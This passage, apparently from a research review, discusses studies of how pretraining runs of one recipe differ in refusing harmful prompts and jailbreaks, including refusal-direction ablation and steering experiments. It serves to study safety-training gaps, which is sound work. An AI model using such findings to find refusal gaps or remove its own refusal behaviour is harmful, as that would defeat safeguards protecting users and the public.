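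The other limitation is model size. Chang and colleagues found the effect of the pretraining run at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, with no clear trend. The effect was somewhat smaller in the largest models when measured by the main judge's refusal labels, but larger when measured by its labels for harmful replies. Neither result can safely be used to predict the effect in models hundreds of times bigger, and few organisations could afford to pretrain such a model three times to measure it.

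### Is chance a rival cause?

The two-way account cannot explain differences between models that share their data and objectives, so to that extent the result falls outside it.

But chance does not explain why the models have weaknesses at all. If safety training had reliably taught refusal on every harmful prompt, all the runs would refuse and there would be no differences to explain. More plausibly, finite safety data leave many ways to extend refusal to new inputs, and each run learns one of them. Missing coverage would then explain why there are gaps, and chance would help determine where they fall. Chance could play the same role if the gaps come from competing objectives. When a model's tendencies to comply and to refuse are nearly equal on some prompt, a slight difference between runs could determine whether it refuses.

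If this reading is right, runs should agree most where safety training is most thorough. The results give this some support. Models trained on the same data in different runs correlated at 0.890 on plain harmful requests, which safety data cover better than jailbreaks, and at 0.811 on jailbreaks. But the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. A better test would measure how close each jailbreak is to the nearest safety example and check whether disagreement between runs grows with that distance. If runs disagreed just as much close to the examples, chance would be affecting more than where the gaps fall.

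The result is another reason to judge coverage by inspecting the safety data, because what a model learns to refuse also depends on the training run. Predictions from the data will be more accurate for kinds of attack than for individual prompts.

### Mechanisms found in a single model

Studies of internal mechanisms usually examine one released model from each family, so some of their findings could be specific to one pretraining run. Chang and colleagues computed refusal directions for 12 models from three runs of the same recipe. The directions had an average cosine of 0.947 between models from the same run and −0.021, nearly a right angle, between models from different runs. Deleting another run's direction from a model hardly affected its refusals.

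The runs may still refuse in the same way, since each network may represent the same thing along different axes. Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation that aligned one run's activations with another's on the same instructions, then applied it to the first run's refusal direction. Deleting the rotated direction from the second model had, on average, about 90% of the effect of deleting that model's own direction. The finding that a single direction can control refusal therefore seems to hold across runs, although the direction itself differs.

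The runs differ in how strongly each prompt activates that direction. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues adjusted a model's activation along its own refusal direction, prompt by prompt, to match the relative strength of the signal in a model from another run. They measured how far this moved the model's profile towards the other's, with the correlation between two models from the same run as the target. If the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and the target was 0.984, the edit would have covered

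(0.90 − 0.82) / (0.984 − 0.82) ≈ 0.49

of the distance. The average over 12 ordered pairs of models was 0.492. When they assigned the signals to the wrong prompts, the profiles moved further apart.

The experiment shows that one number per prompt, the strength of the refusal signal, captures much of the difference between runs, but it doesn't establish that half of the difference arises in that signal. The other model's signal tends to be strong on the prompts it refuses, so copying it into the first model adds refusal on just those prompts. That would make the two profiles more alike even if the original difference arose elsewhere.

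Much of the evidence about personas and refusal comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained only once, so agreement between the teams that study it cannot show that a second run would behave the same way. Comparing Llama with Qwen or Gemma does not isolate the effect of chance either, because their data and safety training also differ. In the work on coupling harm and refusal, a rewording attack left different internal traces in Llama and Qwen, but chance, data or safety training could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their models, so researchers could now check whether a given attack breaks the same step in all three runs of a recipe.
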